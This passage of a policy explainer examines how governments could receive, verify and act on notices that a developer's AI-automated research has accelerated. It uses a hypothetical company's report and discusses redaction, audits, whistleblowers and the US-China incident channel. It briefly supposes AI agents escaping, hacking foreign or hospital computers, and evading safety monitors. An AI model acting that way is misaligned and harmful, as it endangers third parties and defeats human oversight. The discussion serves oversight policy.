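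| Human review | People examined 6% of 40,000 AI-written changes, and 90% of the 120 changes to our main training process | Mostly, from code records |
| Meaningful oversight | Met for the main training process; not met for routine experiments, where supervisors lack time to check each action | Only as the company's own judgment |
| Human understanding | 17 random audits: 14 passes, 1 conditional pass, 2 failures | No; no developer has tried these audits |
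| Safety research | 9% of research computing, down from 12%; the number of safety staff has not changed | Yes for effort, but not for results |
| Safety testing | Six weeks for the latest model, as before; monitors caught 83% of planted violations, down from 91% | Partly; companies use different tests |
| Precautions | We have crossed the threshold in our safety policy; agents now need approval to change the main training process, and we have paused the two projects that failed audits | Yes |
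| Outlook | We expect a factor of 2 to 3 over the next six months, with low confidence | Yes, as a forecast |
| Next step | Our chief scientist will send a fuller report by 15 May | Yes |

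## Who should receive the reports, what may stay secret and how they can be checked

Some lines in Larkfield's specimen notice are much more sensitive than others. Voters might reasonably want to know that the company's models are improving 2.4 times as fast as before. A rival would learn more from how Larkfield divides its computing power between agents and experiments. Legislators have to decide who sees each line and how to check whether it is true.

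### Six possible recipients

| Recipient | What it could do with Larkfield's notice | What could leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Press for new rules, and let independent researchers look for mistakes | Rivals and foreign governments can read whatever the public reads |
| A regulator | Demand more data, compare developers and enforce the law | Hackers may steal the files, and staff may later join a rival |
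| Security agencies | Protect the model from theft and test it for weapons-related skills | Other officials may never hear about it |
| Outside evaluators | Repeat the analysis and challenge the company's conclusions | They may depend on the company for access or money |
| Rival developers | Look for the same problem in their own models | They may copy the method or cut corners to catch up |
| Other governments | Prepare their own defences or negotiate joint limits | They may help their own companies to catch up |

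A regulator seems the best first recipient, because it can ask follow-up questions and pass each part of the notice to someone who can use it. Security agencies know more about weapons and foreign spies, but they share information reluctantly. Khan warns that getting classified knowledge to the people who test models may be harder than gathering it. A security agency may also want Larkfield's best model for its own operations, which would make the agency a poor judge of whether Larkfield should slow down.

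The public can't inspect a data centre, but a large audience notices things a small office misses, as it did with OpenAI's loss record. Fist and colleagues generally favour public disclosure and would restrict only particularly sensitive information to the government.

### Secrets and races

Companies object that disclosure would reveal their methods to competitors. Few lines in Larkfield's notice would do that directly. A rival that reads "2.4 times as fast" learns that such a gain is possible but not how Larkfield achieved it, although the compute figures give some idea of where to look.

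Fist and colleagues think companies and governments can manage this problem. They think most frontier developers in the US and China probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing those would change little. They make an exception for some cutting-edge breakthroughs, especially ones that foreign companies don't have. That exception is large for reports of sharp capability gains, because a breakthrough is one of the likelier causes of such a gain.

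Publishing late would protect some secrets. If Larkfield published its figures after a six-month delay, they would describe models 12 index points behind its current best, compared with 5 points at its old pace. The same delay therefore protects more when progress is fast, but it also leaves the public further out of date.

A report that revealed no methods could still speed up a race if a rival responded to Larkfield's figure by cutting its own safety tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gives this worry some theoretical support. It models teams that can each gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, partly because teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain from being slightly less careful.

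The main reply is that secrecy frightens rivals too. OpenAI's federal blueprint, published in June 2026, argues that a lack of shared measurements and transparency could intensify competition. If a rival's managers think Larkfield is between two and ten months ahead, they may plan for ten. A credible report of a three-month lead would let them be careful, but a report of a ten-month lead would confirm their fears.

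Openness eases a race only when rivals find the truth less alarming than the rumours. A notice of a sharp gain is almost bound to alarm them, while most scheduled reports would contain ordinary news. It therefore seems sensible to let rivals see the scheduled reports after a delay and to keep notices of sharp gains confidential at first.

A more drastic option is for Congress to require any developer that uses a model internally to offer it to researchers at rival companies. Larkfield would then gain less from building a better automated researcher, because its competitors could use it as well. Officials would not have to judge whether the model was dangerous, but they would have to make sure that Larkfield didn't supply a weakened version or charge an absurd price. The biggest drawback is that lagging companies would catch up, which could speed up the whole industry in the short term.

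### Public conclusions, confidential data

A tiered system gives each recipient only part of the report. Larkfield's could work like this:

- The public gets the acceleration factor with its margin of error, any threshold the company has crossed, the precautions it has taken and a description of what is missing.
- The regulator gets the whole notice, plus the test scores and computing logs behind it.
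- A few evaluators read the most sensitive material, such as the training recipe, at Larkfield's offices and take no copies away.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe each redaction, justify it as far as they can without giving away the secret, and keep the redacted text for five years. But the law doesn't set up any routine review of those justifications.

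Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, which would allow "appropriate redactions". The blueprint's categories for redaction are broad enough to cover almost anything, and the annual audit would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the redactions are justified. Khan recommends that companies file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator, and that someone have the authority to settle disputes over what companies remove.

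A useful explanation for a redaction has to include more than "trade secret". Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic could not tell how much the missing evidence should change their minds. Larkfield might write: "We have removed two pages on how our agents choose experiments, because a rival could copy the method. They support our estimate that AI caused 9 of the 14 extra points. An outside reviewer has read them and agrees that they do. We will publish them in a year unless the regulator extends the delay."

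The public and confidential versions of a report should also leave readers with the same impression, unlike the two versions of Anthropic's August report. An outside reviewer could read both versions and certify that the public one is not misleading.

### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI, the federal testing body, the main recipient of reports. CAISI would develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement, a term OpenAI uses broadly to mean AI accelerating AI development. Developers would share "appropriate" measurements with CAISI, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The assessors would also look at highly capable models in internal use, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by not releasing its best model.

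CAISI would use the results to advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping pace. The blueprint doesn't set an interval for the assessments or require an event notice when research speeds up. If Larkfield's next assessment were in December, CAISI might not hear about the April finding for eight months.

OpenAI also proposes requiring developers to have CAISI test their most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan points out that the requirement's force would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff and equipment to keep up. Eight days later, Anthropic published a rival proposal that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

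Khan also questions the reliance on private assessors, most of whom would have to start from scratch. There are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be quicker and more independent. Another weakness is that CAISI would develop its measures with the companies it was measuring. It would be hard to do this without their help, since they have the models and much of the expertise, but CAISI should at least publish the methods it rejects and explain why.

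The blueprint suits OpenAI in some ways, particularly because it would override state laws and give CAISI no veto. But it would also require developers to share measurements of self-improvement with the government, which no current law does. Congress could adopt that requirement without waiting for the rest.

### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project's plan, AI 2040, is far more open. It assumes that the US and China have agreed to limit AI development and that neither trusts the other to comply. Under the plan's preferred option, "total research transparency", frontier developers would make almost all their code, algorithms and experiments public almost immediately. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other details would stay secret.

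Companies would do their research in data centres separate from the ones that serve customers. American and Chinese auditors would make sure the research centres' logs were complete. Anyone could buy computing time in these centres and experiment on the newest models with the same access as the companies' researchers.

To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second and copy all of that data to a public archive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief would need the entire connection for about 23 days to send the model out, and would have to disguise the weights well enough that nobody recognised them in the archive.

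Larkfield would hardly need to file a notice under this system, because outsiders could calculate its acceleration factor themselves. Its rivals could copy a new training method almost at once, which the AI Futures Project counts as an advantage because companies have less reason to race for a lead they can't keep. Independent experts could also check safety claims, and a company would find it harder to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

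The main drawback is that secret projects outside the agreement could use the published research. The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to such projects. Its guess falls to 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area and auditors released only redacted reports, and to 14% if the researchers could not leave or communicate with anyone outside. It acknowledges that its staff are not security experts. If the guesses are roughly right, ordinary confidentiality protects less than companies might hope.

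The AI Futures Project prefers openness because it fears bad regulation more than it fears secret projects. It concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and that leading developers and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan. A country that adopted the plan without an international agreement would give away its research. A national law could still adopt a small part of it, such as giving outside researchers paid access to internal models.

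### The US-China channel

AI 2040 would put Chinese auditors in American data centres. The two governments have so far agreed to much less. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips.

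Five days later the White House announced that the countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, but neither quoted passage defines an incident. Bessent told "The Axios Show" that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups' use of AI for cyber or biological attacks, as Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*.

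In November, Bessent said the two governments also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models. He gave no start date for the channel and no details of how they would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but did not go into what superintelligence means (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

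On these terms, Larkfield's faster research would probably not qualify for an alert, because nothing has gone wrong. The US government would also have little reason to tell China that an American company had taken the lead, and China would have no easy way to check. The channel could be more useful if one of Larkfield's agents escaped and broke into Chinese computers, because without an alert Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack.

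The US and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not continue after the change of US administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because the US sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. An alert about a model is of little use unless someone on each side understands it and has the authority to respond.

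### Records, evaluators and examiners

Anyone checking Larkfield's notice would start with its records, which should include the test scores and settings, the computing logs, and the logs of what its agents did. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers only what a company redacts from published documents, so it would not require the company to keep the data behind an unpublished acceleration factor.

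A company that runs large data centres could easily store the logs. The 10,000 automated researchers in Lermen's example would produce about a trillion tokens a day, which at four bytes each is 4 terabytes a day, or about 1.5 petabytes a year. Larkfield could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of the logs every day to show that it had not rewritten them later. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

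A hash does not show that the records were honest or complete. Larkfield could leave a data centre out of its logs, or never run the test that would reveal the speed-up. Fist and colleagues describe several technologies that could help catch false or missing logs. Power meters could indicate whether chips were training a model or serving customers, and inspectors could rerun a small sample of computing jobs to check that the results matched. An AI inspector could read confidential files, answer one narrow question and then have its memory wiped. None of these technologies is mature, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people worldwide work on them. A company might also be able to disguise its power use, at some cost.

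Outside evaluators can judge whether the records support the company's conclusion, but how well they can do so depends on the terms of their access. METR, for example, could study Anthropic only because the company invited it. A legal right of access should let evaluators choose which records to see, rerun important tests, interview staff without a manager present and publish their disagreement. It should also prevent a company from ending their access because it dislikes a finding.

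An evaluator's funding can also affect its work. One paid by Larkfield may hope for another contract, and one that relies on donations may not have enough staff. The regulator could choose the evaluator and bill Larkfield. But even an independent evaluator would not settle every dispute over the evidence, as METR found at Anthropic.

Government examiners could check more than evaluators can if Congress gave them the power to demand records and enter offices. Fist and colleagues suggest placing CAISI staff inside frontier developers, where they would notice projects and habits that no report mentions. But examiners who spend years beside a company's staff may start to adopt the company's point of view, and some will hope to work there.

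Regular examinations would not require a large staff. METR's assessment took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take 550 person-weeks a year, or about 12 people working 46 weeks each. Finding 12 qualified people would be harder than paying their salaries.

### Whistleblowers, penalties and protection for honest reports

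Employees may know about a speed-up that never appears in the records. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who saw that Larkfield's research had doubled in speed might not qualify. Even an employee who did qualify might not be protected for reporting the doubling, because it is neither illegal nor necessarily dangerous.

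A disclosure duty would fix part of this problem. If SB 53 required Larkfield to report the doubling, hiding it would be illegal, and the law would protect a covered employee who exposed it. Legislators should also extend this protection to all staff and contractors, and to people who go directly to the office that receives the reports.

According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen protection for people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of the law, or dangers to public safety, public health or national security. OpenAI's blueprint would protect employees who raise credible concerns about "severe risks", among other things, but Khan notes that it doesn't define the term. Employees need to know what the law covers before they decide whether to risk their careers.

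Whistleblowing works only if someone knows enough to report a problem. As AI agents take over more of the research, fewer people may see the evidence that it is speeding up. Many of those who do will own shares in the company and could lose money if a regulator slows the company down.

Penalties discourage lying only if they are large and likely enough. California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a developer large under the law. Under federal law, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, but this matters only if companies report to a federal agency.

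It is also hard to prove that an estimate is a lie, because a company can honestly choose a cautious method. A company in Anthropic's position could have defended METR's 1.4 as well as its 1.9. Penalties should therefore focus on the underlying facts, such as test scores, computing logs and the date when an executive first saw the results. Leaving out the company's best model, for example, would be dishonest whichever method it chose.

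Honest companies need protection too, or their lawyers will advise them to write down as little as possible. CIRCIA, the law on reporting cyberattacks, protects companies from lawsuits based solely on the fact that they submitted a required report, and exempts the reports from public-records requests. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would also avoid penalising truthful disclosures.

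This protection should cover the report but not the conduct it describes. Suppose Larkfield reports that its monitors are catching fewer violations, and one of its agents later disables a hospital's computers. The hospital should still be able to sue over the attack. OpenAI also opposes blanket safe harbours, which would free companies from responsibility for severe harm. Even well-designed legal protection can't stop customers or investors from reacting badly to an honest report once they hear about it.

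### What an authority could do with a notice

Suppose the checks work, and an accurate notice from Larkfield reaches the responsible office on 14 April. Officials in the US would have several possible responses, but few that they could impose:

| Response | Who could do it now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more data | CAISI or a state office | CAISI relies on cooperation, and SB 53 gives California no specific power to demand the full assessment |
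| Test the internal model | CAISI, if Larkfield agrees | Testing is voluntary and mostly happens before a release |
| Warn health or cybersecurity agencies | The office that receives the notice | Secrecy rules, and unclear powers to share some reports |
| Help protect the weights from theft | Security agencies, working with Larkfield | Someone has to tell them first |
| Slow or stop internal use of the model | No office has a clear, standing power to order it | Officials would need a new law or a disputed use of an old one |

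In the same "Axios Show" interview, Bessent said that the government's model reviews were voluntary but the administration reserved the right to intervene if a company went ahead despite safety concerns. He did not explain how it would intervene. He said that executives who warn they could lose control of their models "should slow down."

The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand information, conduct its own evaluations of general-purpose models, and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop Larkfield from using it for research in California.

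CAISI's staff and budget are another limit. In June 2026 OpenAI was still urging Congress to make CAISI a permanent institution with clear legal powers. Fist and colleagues want Congress to expand it to 184 staff, with at least $84 million a year and a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. They call this a minimum and expect that managing a response to automated research would take substantially more. By comparison, the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover only developers that each spend at least $100 million a year on training.

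Officials also need a plan for responding to a rapid rise in capabilities caused by automated research. As of August, the government and the companies had not agreed on any guidelines for this. Fist and colleagues propose that CAISI write guidelines in advance that set thresholds and a response to each. If a threshold were crossed, officials might consider moving researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety work, defences or wider use of existing models. The guidelines would also cover how companies could do this while staying in business.

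For Larkfield, such a plan might call for a technical meeting within three days, an independent test of the new model within two weeks, and extra human review until the test was finished. If the company had not agreed to these steps in advance, officials would have to negotiate each one in April.

A notice could also make matters worse if nobody acted on it. Larkfield's managers could say they had told the government, while officials could say they had no authority to intervene. As the two sides worked out who was responsible, Larkfield's best model would keep gaining 2 points a month on the index, an increase that used to take almost two and a half months.
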